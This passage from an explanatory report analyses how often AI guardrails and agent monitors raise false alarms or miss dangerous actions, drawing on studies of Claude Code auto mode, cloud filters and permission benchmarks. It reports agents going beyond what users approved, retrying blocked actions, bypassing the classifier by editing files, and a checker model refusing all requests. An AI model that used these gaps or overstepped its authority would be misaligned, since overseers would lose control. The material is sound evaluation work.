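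Test sets contain many dangerous examples, which can make a detector's precision much higher than it would be in deployment, where such examples are rarer. Abbasi and colleagues examined eleven evaluations of detectors for compromised or abnormal agents. In the test sets that also included normal items, attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the total, and no evaluation varied the share. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports precision of 97% to 99% on a set of runs in which 87% had failed. At a recall of 63% and a false positive rate of 10%, precision would be 25% if 5% of runs failed, and 6% if 1% did.

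A detector's precision also depends on the kind of harmless sessions it is run on. One of Abbasi and colleagues' detectors flagged 12% of ordinary harmless sessions but 39% of a harder set of harmless sessions. With 2% of sessions hijacked, its precision would be about 12% if the rest were all ordinary and 4% if they were all like the harder set. A company whose everyday work resembles the harder set would get about three times as many false alerts from this detector as one whose work resembles the ordinary sessions.

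Even a perfect score may leave the answer open. Another of their detectors flagged none of 825 harmless sessions, but a sample of that size is still compatible with a true false positive rate of about 0.4%. If one session in 10,000 were hijacked, the detector's precision could be anywhere from about 2% to 100%. (Its good score also owed much to wording that the benchmark's generator had left in the data.)

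A company can't work out the base rate by counting its alerts either. In the agent example, the monitor raises 408 alerts a day if one action in 10,000 is harmful and 401 if one in 100,000 is. The daily count varies by about 20 by chance alone, so reviewers have to investigate the alerts to tell the two cases apart. If they confirm about eight harmful actions a day and recall really is 83%, about ten occur each day. But the recall figure comes from a test, and real attacks may be harder to catch.

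Since precision is so uncertain, *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* recommends setting the alert threshold by how many alerts a team can review. The team doesn't need to know the base rate for this, because nearly all alerts are false when harm is rare. Two reviewers working eight hours each, at five minutes an alert, can review 192 alerts a day. With 100,000 actions to check each day, that allows a false positive rate of just under 0.2%. The team still has to find out how much harm the monitor misses at that threshold.

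### When is an alert worth checking?

An alert that is 98% likely to be false can still deserve attention if checking it is cheap and ignoring it could be disastrous. Let p be the precision, C the cost of checking one alert, and L the average loss that a check prevents when the alert is true. Checking pays for itself if

p × L > C, or equivalently p > C / L

If a reviewer's time costs $60 an hour, a five-minute check costs $5. At 2% precision, checking is worthwhile if it prevents an average loss of more than about $250 per true alert. At a base rate of 1 in 100,000, the break-even loss rises to about $2,400. Losing a production database would cost far more than either amount, but a badly named file would not.

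The condition for an automatic block is slightly different, p × L > (1 − p) × C, because a block costs money only when the action is harmless. If a mistaken block costs a ten-cent retry, blocking at 2% precision pays when the harmful actions it stops would each have caused an average loss of more than about $5. A false positive rate that would overwhelm a review team can therefore be tolerable when the agent handles the block itself.

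L also depends on when the check happens. Abbasi and colleagues' detectors score sessions that have already finished, so a reviewer can only undo what is still reversible or stop further damage, which may save much less than the full loss. L also shrinks if reviewers overlook some true alerts. If tired reviewers recognise only half of them, the break-even loss doubles.

Average precision can mislead a company that is choosing a threshold. In the first section's example, the high threshold gave 169 alerts, 70 of them true, and the low threshold gave 585 alerts, 90 of them true. Suppose a check costs a tenth of the loss it could prevent, so the break-even precision is 10%. The 416 alerts added by the low threshold aren't worth checking, because only 20 of them, or about 5%, are true. The company does better with the high threshold, even though the low threshold's average precision of about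 15% is above break-even.

A company can also wait for more evidence before acting. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* notes that acting on every signal is expensive and ignoring signals makes a detector useless, and calculates how long to wait before responding. In simulations, a simplified version of its waiting rule did better than "m-strike" policies, which resemble Claude Code's practice of calling in a person after three consecutive blocks.

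How much a second alert adds depends on whether the monitor's errors are independent. Suppose an agent retries a flagged action in a slightly different form, and the monitor flags it again. If the errors were independent, the second alert would multiply the odds by 208 again and raise precision from 2% to 81%. If the same harmless feature triggered both alerts, precision would stay at 2%. Waiting for a second alert is safe only when the monitor holds each action back in the meantime or when the harm builds up over several actions, unlike deleting a database, which does all the damage in one step.

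## How often do deployed AI guardrails stop legitimate work?

Most of the calculations so far used Anthropic's measured rate for Claude Code's action classifier, which blocks 0.4% of harmless actions. Measured rates for other guardrails range from less than 0.1% to 91%. Some of that spread comes from real differences between guardrails, but much of it comes from what the testers counted and which harmless items they chose.

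### Claude Fable 5 at launch

When Claude Fable 5 launched in June 2026, its safety classifiers redirected flagged requests to the older Claude Opus 4.8 in under 5% of sessions. Anthropic wrote that it had tuned the classifiers conservatively to release the model quickly, and that they would sometimes flag harmless requests. That figure includes justified flags, so false alarms affected a smaller share of sessions, but Anthropic did not estimate how much smaller.

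Anthropic did not give a comparable rate per request. If every session had 20 requests and the flags were independent, 5% of sessions would correspond to about 0.26% of requests. If each affected session instead had five flagged requests, the rate would be 1.25%. Repeated flags are plausible. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that a user who switches back to Fable may set off the same safeguard again because the flagged text stays in the conversation.

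Anthropic's earlier classifiers stopped far less. These "constitutional classifiers" learn from examples that a model writes to fit a set of rules about what to allow and what to block. In early 2025, Anthropic reported that they raised refusals on a sample of its ordinary chat traffic by 0.38 percentage points, a rise that could be due to chance. In January 2026, it reported that the next generation refused 0.05% of traffic. Part of the gap between 0.05% and 5% arises because the 5% figure counts sessions. Another reason is that the earlier classifiers covered only a small selection of questions related to weapons, while Fable 5's covered most of biology and chemistry and a good deal of cybersecurity.

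### Fewer false alarms in biology, more in coding

Anthropic retrained the biology classifier in August 2026 and cut fallbacks to the weaker model by about 85% in its tests. It expected the improvement to show mostly in everyday questions, such as what a lab result means or how a cell works. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, so professional biologists gained much less than patients or students did.

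No miss rate has been published, so it is unknown whether the new classifier also misses more. Greater accuracy was probably not the only cause of the drop, because Anthropic says it also moved the classifier's boundary to let more requests pass.

Some evidence shows that Anthropic's monitors miss misuse, though it doesn't concern the August change. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia et al., 2026) describes a monitor that prompts the model, after each response, to assess the safety of the conversation so far. Since June it has found large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had not identified. On Fable 5, with a false positive rate of 1%, it flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flags, and 94% of the high-priority ones. Because the stronger classifier is the standard, harmful conversations that both overlook don't count as misses. A false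 alarm from this monitor takes up a reviewer's time but doesn't stop the user, who already has the answer.

Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5's new cybersecurity classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but did not say how much more often. Soon after the model's launch, a jailbreak (a way of prompting a model past its safeguards) led to US export controls, and Anthropic suspended access. The model returned around 1 July with the new classifier, which blocks that jailbreak in over 99% of cases, according to Poireault (2026) in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*.

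As of September, Anthropic charges for some requests that its classifiers refuse before Fable has written anything, but only in the categories with the lowest false positive rates: biology, frontier AI development and distillation (copying a model's abilities). It doesn't charge for such refusals in other categories, including offensive cybersecurity. Biologists are less likely than before to have a legitimate request refused, but they may be charged when it happens.

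### What the fallbacks did to benchmark scores

Benchmarks give a rough measure of how often guardrails stop legitimate work, since almost none of their questions come from attackers. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, collected results from several outside testers in June 2026. One of them, the testing company Artificial Analysis, found that Fable 5 fell back to Opus 4.8 on about 8% of the tasks in its overall index, mostly on science questions. Fable 5 still came first with Opus 4.8's answers included in its score.

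Another tester, Vals AI, scored Fable 5 twice, once including the fallback answers and once counting every refusal as a failure. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the score dropped from 93.18% to 55.56%, and Fable 5 went from second place to 94th. Only refusals can explain the difference, so the classifiers must have refused at least 37.6% of the questions. Vals AI's overall index barely changed, from 75.14% to 74.92%, which shows that an average over many subjects can hide such a loss almost completely.

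The lower score applies to developers who use Fable 5 through the API without a fallback, because their flagged requests get no answer. In Anthropic's own apps, Opus 4.8 answers flagged requests instead, so users lose the difference in quality between the two models.

On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks for agents, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed alone, and Opus 4.8 passed 15.8%. When Fable 5's safeguards handed part or all of a task to Opus 4.8, the pass rate was 17.6%. The handed-over tasks may have been harder or easier, so the fallback doesn't necessarily explain the whole five-point gap between 22.8% and 17.6%. The evaluators also reported that Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks. Its overall pass rate of 22.0% would fit a handover rate of about 15%, so the two figures probably count different things.

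In September, Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which share the same weights (the numbers a model learns in training), but Mythos has fewer safeguards. Fable scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, and Anthropic attributed the gap to Fable's cybersecurity safeguards. The blogger paddo (2026) argues in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* that the tasks had nothing to do with cybersecurity. If so, the gap measures how much false alarms reduce performance on a coding agent's everyday work.

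A user may not notice these losses, because Claude Code recorded each model switch in a separate log entry and not in the answer. Testers had to search the logs to find out which model had done the work.

### Three cloud platforms, tested by a security vendor

The clearest comparison of commercial guardrails is Unit 42's *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market?*, which tested the built-in filters of three large cloud platforms. Unit 42 is the research team of Palo Alto Networks, which sells its own AI security products. It did not name the platforms, so customers can't check the results or use them to choose a supplier.

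The team sent 1,000 harmless prompts and 123 malicious ones to each of the three platforms. All three used the same language model, with every filter at its strictest setting. The harmless prompts included general knowledge questions, university mathematics, Python code and requests for pictures. The malicious prompts had all succeeded as jailbreaks in earlier tests.

| | Harmless prompts blocked on input | Malicious prompts blocked on input |
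|---|---|---|
| Platform 1 | 1 of 1,000 (0.1%) | 65 of 123 (53%) |
| Platform 2 | 6 of 1,000 (0.6%) | 112 of 123 (91%) |
| Platform 3 | 131 of 1,000 (13.1%) | 114 of 123 (93%) |

Platform 3 blocked 125 more harmless prompts than Platform 2 but only two more attacks, so its extra false alarms came with little improvement in detection, at least for these attacks. Platforms 1 and 2 seem to show the usual trade-off between false alarms and misses, although the difference between one false alarm and six could be due to chance alone.

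The output filters, which check the models' answers, rarely triggered. They wrongly blocked two harmless answers, both on Platform 2, and caught at most two harmful ones on any platform. In many cases the model had already refused the malicious prompt, so there was nothing harmful to catch. Few alarms from an output filter therefore don't show that it is accurate, because it may have had little to catch.

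The rates also depend on which prompts Unit 42 tested. Of Platform 3's 131 false alarms, 95 were mathematics questions and 25 were requests to review code. All seven false alarms on the other two platforms' input filters were code reviews, so a software company can expect a higher rate of false alarms than the average. Unit 42 finished its tests before 10 March 2025, and the platforms may have changed their filters since then.

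### Agents that plan and act

Guardrails for chatbots check requests and answers, while guardrails for agents can also check plans and individual actions. In *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a guardrail's false alarms depend on when it checks the agent. They used agents that controlled a simulated household robot and added one guardrail at a time. A perception check examines the instruction before the agent starts planning, with or without a picture of the room. A planning check examines the finished plan, and a control check examines each action just before the robot carries it out.

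The test gave the guardrails 300 safe household tasks, along with unsafe instructions disguised by five kinds of attack. Llama Guard, a moderation model from Meta, wrongly stopped 2.68% of the safe tasks when it checked the instruction. When it checked the plan, it wrongly stopped 18.39% if the language model DeepSeek-V3.2 had written the plan and 21.67% if GPT-4o had. Checking the plan did not stop more attacks. With GPT-4o, it let 44% through, compared with 40% when Llama Guard checked the instruction.

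The next table gives more of the GPT-4o results. The third column counts safe tasks the robot finished, and the last counts attacks in which the guardrail never intervened.

| Guardrail and what it checks | Safe tasks stopped | Safe tasks completed | Attacks let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guardrail | – | 65% | – |
| AgentSpec, each action | 3% | 64% | 80% |
| Llama Guard, plan and picture | 12% | 58% | 66% |
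| EMBGuard, plan and picture | 19% | 51% | 66% |
| Llama Guard, plan only | 22% | 53% | 44% |
| EMBGuard, plan only | 31% | 46% | 38% |
| RoboSafe, each action | 91% | 11% | 7% |

Task completion generally fell as false alarms rose, but by less than the false alarm rate. Llama Guard's check on plans stopped 22% of safe tasks, but completion fell by only 12 percentage points. The robot failed about a third of the tasks even without a guardrail, and stopping a task that would have failed anyway does not lower the completion rate.

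RoboSafe performed best against attacks in the test, but it also stopped nine in ten safe tasks. Wang and colleagues attribute this to its safety conditions, which are written by a language model and were far too sensitive in ordinary situations. AgentSpec barely interfered with safe work but let four in five attacks through.

Some of the best evidence about false alarms for command-line agents comes from an audit of mistakes made by one guardrail, AGrail. It has a language model write safety checks for each situation and keeps a memory of earlier ones. In *Agent MechSuits*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran AGrail on 236 steps taken by a small agent, 158 of them harmless, and sorted its errors by type. They wanted to explain why their own detector did better, which gave them a reason to dwell on AGrail's faults, although Luo was also first author on the AGrail paper.

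| Harmless step that AGrail flagged | Count |
|---|---|
| Reading logs or analysing errors | 15 |
| Listing or counting files | 15 |
| Deleting files that the task said to delete | 13 |
| Working near words linked to administrator rights, such as "sudo" | 6 |
| Refusing or stopping a malicious task | 3 |

One step can appear in several rows, so the counts don't add up to the total number of false alarms. AGrail's reported scores imply about 22 false alarms, or 14% of the harmless steps, and about 13 missed attacks, though the audit lists only two missed attacks. On these figures, false alarms and missed attacks were closer in number than the audit suggests, although Luo and colleagues conclude that false positives dominate AGrail's errors. The types of false alarm are still informative because reading logs, listing files and deleting temporary files are much of what a coding agent does. In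 the last row, AGrail raised an alarm although the agent had acted safely, apparently because the task itself was malicious.

Luo and colleagues also measured how often their own system stopped harmless work. Judging again by the reported scores, its detector raised only about five false alarms (3%) on the same 158 harmless steps. But false alarms add up over a task's several steps, and with the system on, the agent failed about 9% of the harmless tasks it had completed with the system off.

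### Why harmless work looks dangerous

Many dangerous requests use the same words as legitimate professional work, such as "exploit" and "pathogen", which appear in prompts from attackers and from people who defend against attacks and disease. AGrail's errors show how a guardrail can come to rely on such words. Its memory had filled up with broad warnings about deletion, permissions, scripts and logs. These warnings suited many of the attacks but were too coarse to show whether a particular deletion was harmful. Interpreting the words more accurately would fix many errors of this kind.

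In other cases, legitimate and harmful work involve the same steps. To make a live vaccine, scientists have to grow the pathogen it protects against. Anthropic also gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, whose developers first isolated the parts of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Even a classifier that interpreted such a request correctly couldn't identify whether a drug company or a poisoner had sent it.

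The classifier lacks context about the person making the request. Anthropic makes this point about penetration testing, in which a company pays specialists to break into its own systems. The legitimate job and the crime differ in who does the work and with whose permission, and a prompt rarely proves either. Anthropic therefore intends Fable 5's classifiers to block all such requests until it has better ways to recognise trusted users. Whether blocking a hired tester counts as a false alarm depends on which definition from the first section is used, but the tester has to do the job without Fable 5 either way.

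The context a guardrail misses can also be mundane. In the audit, AGrail treated deleting files as destructive even though the task had called for it. *POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared how well guardrails judged single statements and whole conversations about programming and cybersecurity. Of the 14 guardrails that performed well enough to compare, 12 judged conversations better than single statements in programming, and 13 did so in cybersecurity.

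Giving a guardrail more context can make it miss more attacks or raise more false alarms. When Wang and colleagues gave Llama Guard a picture of the room along with the plan, its false alarm rate fell from 22% to 12%, but the share of attacks it let through rose from 44% to 66%. They suggest that a picture full of ordinary household objects dilutes the signs of danger in the text, so even attacks look safer. Fable 5's classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, search results and its memory of earlier conversations, so text that the user never typed can trigger a block.

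Llama Guard probably raised more alarms over plans than over instructions because of the action verbs in the plans. The plan for a harmless request such as "Make me a salad" might tell the robot to pick up a knife, slice a tomato and throw something away. Wang and colleagues consider this explanation plausible but did not test it separately. If it is right, the same should happen with coding agents, because a request to "clean up the project" turns into a list of delete commands.

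Some false alarms are deliberate. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four groups, from prohibited to benign. It wants to allow many requests in the second safest group, such as scanning public systems or looking for flaws that other tools can already find, but it still blocks a large fraction of them as part of the safety margin described in the first section. Anthropic made this margin wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models, so a request has to look very clearly safe to get through. Even requests in the safest group, which includes debugging, installing security updates and analysing logs, are sometimes blocked.

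Safeguards are wide partly because attackers can probe a visible one, rewording a request until it passes, so a narrow boundary doesn't hold for long. Anthropic at first hid one set of Fable 5's safeguards from users. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), it explained that hidden safeguards could be narrower and produce very few false positives. Within days it called this the wrong trade-off, apologised and made the safeguards visible. The few users whom a hidden safeguard wrongly affects can't report the error, because they have no way of knowing about it.

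### Hard test sets and ordinary traffic

Kang and colleagues made their test difficult by having language models write harmful examples that broke specific safety rules, then rewrite each one to follow the rule while keeping the topic. Across 19 guardrails, average precision on the social media items was 70% and average recall was 48%. Since half of the items are harmless, this corresponds to a false positive rate of roughly 20%. Kang and colleagues nevertheless concluded that guardrails lean towards letting content through, because on average the guardrails missed more than half of the harmful items.

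A 20% rate in ordinary use would make a product almost unusable, but most ordinary requests have no harmful twin. If a guardrail flags a share h of hard harmless items and a share e of easy ones, and hard items make up a share s of all harmless traffic, its overall false positive rate is

f = s × h + (1 − s) × e

Suppose a guardrail has a false alarm rate of 20% on hard harmless requests and 0.1% on easy ones. If one harmless request in a hundred is hard, the overall rate is about 0.3%, and two thirds of the false alarms come from the hard requests. For a security team whose harmless requests are half hard, the overall rate is about 10%. The 20%, 0.3% and 10% figures are all correct for this guardrail, but each applies to a different mix of requests.

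False alarm rates also differ among hard test sets. Llama Guard 2, an older version of Meta's model, caught 86% of the harmful cybersecurity items in Kang and colleagues' test and 87% of the harmful legal ones. If half the items in each subject were harmless, its scores imply that it flagged about 10% of the harmless cybersecurity items and about 92% of the harmless legal ones.

Most of the harmless prompts in Unit 42's study were everyday ones, so its false positive rates are closer to what ordinary users would see. Its attacks had all worked before, so its catch rates are closer to a worst case. The benchmark in the audit of AGrail included harmless steps built to resemble attacks, so its 14% figure for false alarms is probably higher than the same agent would produce in everyday work.

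Ordinary traffic is unlabelled, whereas testers who write their own prompts know which ones they meant to be harmless. To turn a rate from a hard test set into a forecast, a company needs to know s for its own users, and it can only learn this by having people read and label a sample of those users' requests.

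## Can a second monitor clear the first one's false alarms?

A second monitor can clear most of the first one's false alarms, but it usually clears some correct alarms too. In a cascade, the second monitor examines only what the first has flagged, and the system blocks an action only if both flag it. Adding a monitor this way reduces false alarms and increases misses, whereas adding one that can block on its own does the opposite.

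### The arithmetic of a cascade

Suppose the first monitor has a false positive rate of f₁ and a recall of R₁. The second monitor confirms a share g of the first one's false alarms and a share r of its correct alarms. For the whole cascade,

false positive rate = f₁ × g

recall = R₁ × r

Neither g nor r can exceed 1, so a second monitor can only lower both rates. The table uses two copies of the example monitor from the first section and assumes that they err independently.

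| Arrangement | Harmless actions flagged | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| One monitor, low threshold | 5% | 10% |
| One monitor, high threshold | 1% | 30% |
| Two at the low threshold, either can block | 9.8% | 1% |
| Two at the low threshold, in a cascade | 0.25% | 19% |

The cascade does better on both counts than one monitor at the high threshold, but only because the two copies make different mistakes. The rate g applies to harmless actions that the first monitor has already flagged, and whatever caused the first false alarm may well cause a second. If the two monitors' false alarms had a correlation of 0.5, the second monitor would also flag about half of the first one's false alarms, and the cascade would flag 2.6% of harmless actions instead of 0.25%.

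However, a cascade misses fewer dangerous actions when its two monitors tend to catch the same ones. If their detections had a correlation of 0.5, the cascade would miss 14.5% of dangerous actions instead of 19%. The best second monitor for a cascade therefore flags the same dangerous actions as the first but different harmless ones. When either monitor can block on its own, the best second monitor flags different dangerous actions and the same harmless ones.

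The second monitor examines only the actions the first one flags, so it can't catch anything the first one missed. It therefore makes sense for the first monitor to err on the side of flagging. The second can be slow and expensive because it has few actions to examine.

### Claude Code's two stages

Claude Code's auto mode is a cascade with an allowlist in front of it. Read-only actions, edits inside the project and commands that the developer's own rules allow mostly skip the classifier. In Anthropic's March 2026 design, auto mode starts by suspending the broadest of those rules, such as one that allows any Python command, because they would let the commands most able to do damage skip the classifier.

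Narrow allowlist rules stay in force. Anthropic's configuration guide warns that even a narrow rule can let a destructive argument through, and it describes a setting that sends almost every shell command to the classifier but adds some delay. An allowlist removes all false alarms for the actions it covers, but it also removes any chance of catching a dangerous one.

The remaining actions go to the classifier's quick first stage. If it flags an action, the second stage receives the same input with a new final instruction to reason carefully. Anthropic published error rates for the first stage alone and for both stages together. Dividing the combined rate by the first-stage rate gives the share of flags that the second stage confirmed.

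| Test set | First stage alone | Both stages | First-stage flags confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls, share wrongly blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% | about 5% |
| 52 real overeager actions, share missed | 6.6% | 17% | about 89% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data, share missed | 1.8% | 5.7% | about 96% |

In 10,000 harmless calls, the first stage would raise about 850 false alarms and the second would clear about 810 of them. The second stage also made mistakes on the 52 overeager actions, in which the agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user would approve. It cleared five or six that the first stage had rightly flagged, though the true rate of such mistakes is uncertain because the set is so small.

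In the earlier example of 100,000 actions a day, ten of them harmful, the second stage would remove about 8,100 false alarms a day and let through one more harmful action. At ten cents per retry, those false alarms would cost about $810. If retries were the only cost, the second stage would be worth having only if the extra harmful action did less damage than that. False alarms can also interrupt people. If the false positive rate is 8.5% and errors are independent, about one in 18 sessions of 100 actions would contain three false blocks in a row, which is enough to bring in a person.

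Anthropic found that the full classifier had recognised the danger in most of the actions it missed, but had wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to them. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't mentioned overwriting the repository's history. A stage that reasons at length may have more chances to find something that resembles consent, which would help explain why the second stage clears some correct alarms. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. In a later Anthropic study, auto mode still blocked far more dangerous commands than paid human testers did.

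### Choosing what the classifier reads

The second stage gets more time to reason but no new facts. It can correct a hasty judgement, but it can't work out who owns a job if neither the user's messages nor the agent's commands identify the owner.

Anthropic withheld the agent's explanations and tool results from the classifier partly for security, as the first section described, but it also tested the alternatives. When the classifier received both, it did worse on the overeager actions. Anthropic suspects a shorter transcript is easier to read and leaves the agent less room to influence the verdict. When the classifier received only the tool calls, without the user's messages, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things users had plainly asked for.

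By August 2026, Anthropic had started giving the classifier a few selected facts, such as the current state of the repository before a command that could discard uncommitted work, and whether the destination of a push is public or private. Anthropic made these changes during a test in which Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. The miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks that Anthropic had never had access to, the revised classifier caught about half of those the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught.

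Anthropic did not report a false positive rate for the revised classifier. The extra facts may have reduced both kinds of error, or the classifier may simply block more than before.

### Denials, retries and the limits on them

When Claude Code sends the agent the reason for a block, it adds an instruction to find a safer way and not to work around the restriction. *Shall We Approve?* (2026), which tests a different approval system for coding agents, shows how this can work. A user asked an agent to update a database with a command that would also have deleted three tables. The system blocked the command and explained why, so the agent backed up the database and ran only the update.

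That block was correct, and there was a safer way to get the same result. A mistaken block is harder to get past when it stops the only way to do something. If the user wants to restart a service and the classifier blocks the restart, the agent can only try the same thing in another form. The developer may have to step in, either by marking the denied action for a retry or by saying more exactly what they want done. Under Anthropic's current rules, asking Claude to "clean up the repo" does not authorise it to overwrite the repository's history with a force-push, but asking it to "force-push this branch" does.

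Retries also give a dangerous action more opportunities to get past the classifier. If the classifier catches 83% of dangerous actions and its errors are independent, an agent that tries three versions of the same action has a 43% chance of getting at least one through. The real chance is probably lower, because the versions resemble each other and a classifier that blocks one is likely to block the others for the same reason.

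The limits of three consecutive denials or 20 in total keep an agent from trying indefinitely. At a false positive rate of 0.4%, an agent accumulates 20 false denials after an average of 5,000 harmless checked actions. At 8.5%, the average is about 235.

For its misalignment monitoring service, OpenAI, by contrast, tells developers not to retry a blocked workflow until a person has compared what the agent did with what it was supposed to do. A false alarm takes up that person's time and ends a conversation that usually can't resume. In July 2026, OpenAI described a gentler version for long-running sessions, in which the monitor pauses the work and alerts the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm was false.

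As the first section noted, Gusto saw a denial in about 10% of sessions, but this figure doesn't separate false denials from correct ones. Vorwerck (2026), writing for Anthropic in *Running auto mode in production*, takes it as evidence that the classifier does useful work without slowing down legitimate tasks.

The 10% figure supports neither half of that claim. If each session had about 26 checked actions and the false positive rate was 0.4%, false alarms alone would cause a denial in 10% of sessions. So most of Gusto's denials could be false or most could be correct. One Gusto engineer told Vorwerck that the block he ran into made sense, but someone would have to label a sample of the denials to learn how typical that was.

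### A stress test with very different results

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that auto mode let through 81.0% of dangerous actions and blocked 19.8% of harmless ones. The tests took place in April 2026, soon after Anthropic published a miss rate of 17% and a false positive rate of 0.4% for auto mode.

The AmPermBench benchmark has 128 requests for four kinds of maintenance: deleting old code branches, cancelling computing jobs, restarting services and deleting stored files. The requests deliberately vary in how ambiguous they are. One names the exact job to cancel, another asks the agent to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812", and another refers only to "the stale jobs" in a range of tickets. An answer key lists what the agent may change for each request, and any action that affects something else counts as dangerous.

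The agent attempted 253 actions that would change something. A language model judged each one against the answer key, and a human who checked 50 of these judgements agreed with 44.

| Actions | Dangerous ones let through | Harmless ones blocked |
|---|---|---|
| All 253 | 115 of 142 (81.0%) | 22 of 111 (19.8%) |
| 160 that the classifier examined | 64 of 91 (70.3%) | 22 of 69 (31.9%) |
| 93 file edits that skipped the classifier | 51 of 51 (100%) | 0 of 42 (0%) |

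Auto mode blocked 19.0% of the dangerous actions and 19.8% of the harmless ones, so a block was no evidence that an action was dangerous. About 55% of the blocked actions were dangerous, compared with 56% of all actions. Leaving out the file edits doesn't change this, since the classifier blocked 30% of the dangerous actions it examined and 32% of the harmless ones.

Part of the 81% comes from actions that auto mode didn't check. The test kept its records of jobs and stored files in ordinary project files. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for deleting something, it edited those files instead, and auto mode doesn't check edits inside a project. On the file deletion tasks, 49 of the 78 misses happened this way. Anthropic's reason for the exemption is that developers can review and undo edits through version control. That is true in many projects, but an edit to a file that controls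 live infrastructure can take effect before anyone reviews it.

AmPermBench's harmless actions were also unusually hard to judge. Anthropic's 10,000 calls came from whatever work its employees' agents were doing, whereas every harmless action in AmPermBench changes something and has similar targets nearby that the agent must leave alone. If auto mode wrongly blocks 31.9% of such actions, they could account for Anthropic's entire 0.4% false-alarm rate while making up only one in 80 of its employees' calls. At that rate, if errors were independent, an agent doing work like AmPermBench's would encounter three false blocks in a row after an average of about 44 harmless actions.

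The classifier and the allowlist together blocked 35% of harmless actions on production targets (the live systems that customers use), compared with 9% on development systems and other low-impact targets. The miss rate fell only from 88% to 75%. Anthropic's current default settings treat any host with "prod" in its name as sensitive until the developer lists the sensitive ones. If the April version used a similar rule, that would explain some of the extra false alarms.

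The dangerous actions also came from different sources. Anthropic took its 52 from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. That set excludes dangerous actions that nobody noticed, which may also be harder for a classifier to catch. AmPermBench doesn't depend on anyone noticing, but its dangerous actions come from requests that its designers deliberately made ambiguous.

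Ji and colleagues therefore warn against comparing their rates directly with Anthropic's. They also found that the agent finished about 33% of tasks without touching anything off limits when auto mode was on, compared with 30% when all permission checks were off. The difference is about four tasks out of 128, and each task ran only once in each mode, so it could easily be chance.

### Breaking rules that nobody stated

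AmPermBench's answer key also applies rules that some of the requests don't contain. When a request refers to "the stale jobs" without the word "my", the agent is still allowed to cancel only the user's own jobs under the key. A careful colleague would probably ask before cancelling someone else's job, so it is reasonable to call approving the cancellation a mistake, though a different one from approving something the user has forbidden.

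In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) reran AmPermBench in newer versions of Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. Across the three products, the permission checkers examined 143 actions that the answer key prohibits. In 132 of them, the rule the agent broke appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent's tools had returned.

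They then added the missing rules to the requests, such as one that let the agent delete only files belonging to a certain user and project. The same checkers then judged the same actions again.

| Product | Misses, original request | Misses, rules added | False blocks, original request | False blocks, rules added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
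| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Both error rates fell for every product, which a change of threshold can't achieve. When the agents redid all the tasks with the rules included, none of them attempted a prohibited action in 384 runs. Most of the errors on this benchmark therefore came from missing rules rather than an inability to apply them. However, the added rules were complete and correct because they came from the answer key, whereas real users would have to think of the rules first.

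The rates for Claude Code are based on only 24 prohibited actions, and its checker gave inconsistent results on them. It missed 13, 10 and 16 of them in three passes over the same actions and the original requests.

Yang and colleagues also tested whether more context would help nine language models that were given the same checking instructions. Without the missing rules, showing the models the results of the agent's tools increased misses from 58% to 62%. With the rules, it cut misses from 9% to 2%. The effect was largest for cancelled jobs, because a cancellation command often contains only a job number, and the owner's name appears in an earlier tool result.

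This result complicates Anthropic's decision to withhold tool results from its classifier. Like Anthropic, Yang and colleagues found that tool results did not reduce misses when the permission was vague, although the extra information about targets cut false blocks from 25% to 16%. When the permission was clear, the classifier needed the tool results to identify whose job was involved. But Yang and colleagues did not plant hostile text in the results, so they did not test the security risk that led Anthropic to withhold them.

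A more capable model can make the second stage worse. When Yang and colleagues replaced Claude Code's checker with the stronger Claude Opus 5.5, the new model refused all 197 requests that reached the second stage. Claude Code blocks an action when its checker gives no verdict, so the second stage no longer cleared anything. Misses fell from ten of the 24 prohibited actions to one, but false blocks rose from 23 to 134 on a separate set of 224 permitted actions. A monitoring team that looked only at misses would have concluded that the new checker was a large improvement.

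Codex's checker rates how well the user has authorised an action and how much harm the action could do, but it had a problem combining these ratings. After the researchers added the rules, it rated 30 prohibited actions as poorly authorised but only medium risk, and approved 16 of them. In nearly all of these cases, its stated reasons included that the action was small or reversible.

A command can have hidden dangers even when the user has explicitly permitted it. *Shall We Approve?* describes a user who asked an agent to deploy a project by running a particular program. The program also overwrote some of the project's source code, which neither the request nor the command revealed, and auto mode allowed the command. The paper's system first runs each command in a sandbox and gives the approving model a short report of what changed. This added about half a second to each command it allowed.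 A second monitor like this has evidence the first one lacks, so it has a better chance of clearing false alarms without also clearing correct ones.

### A thousand alerts from tens of millions of sessions

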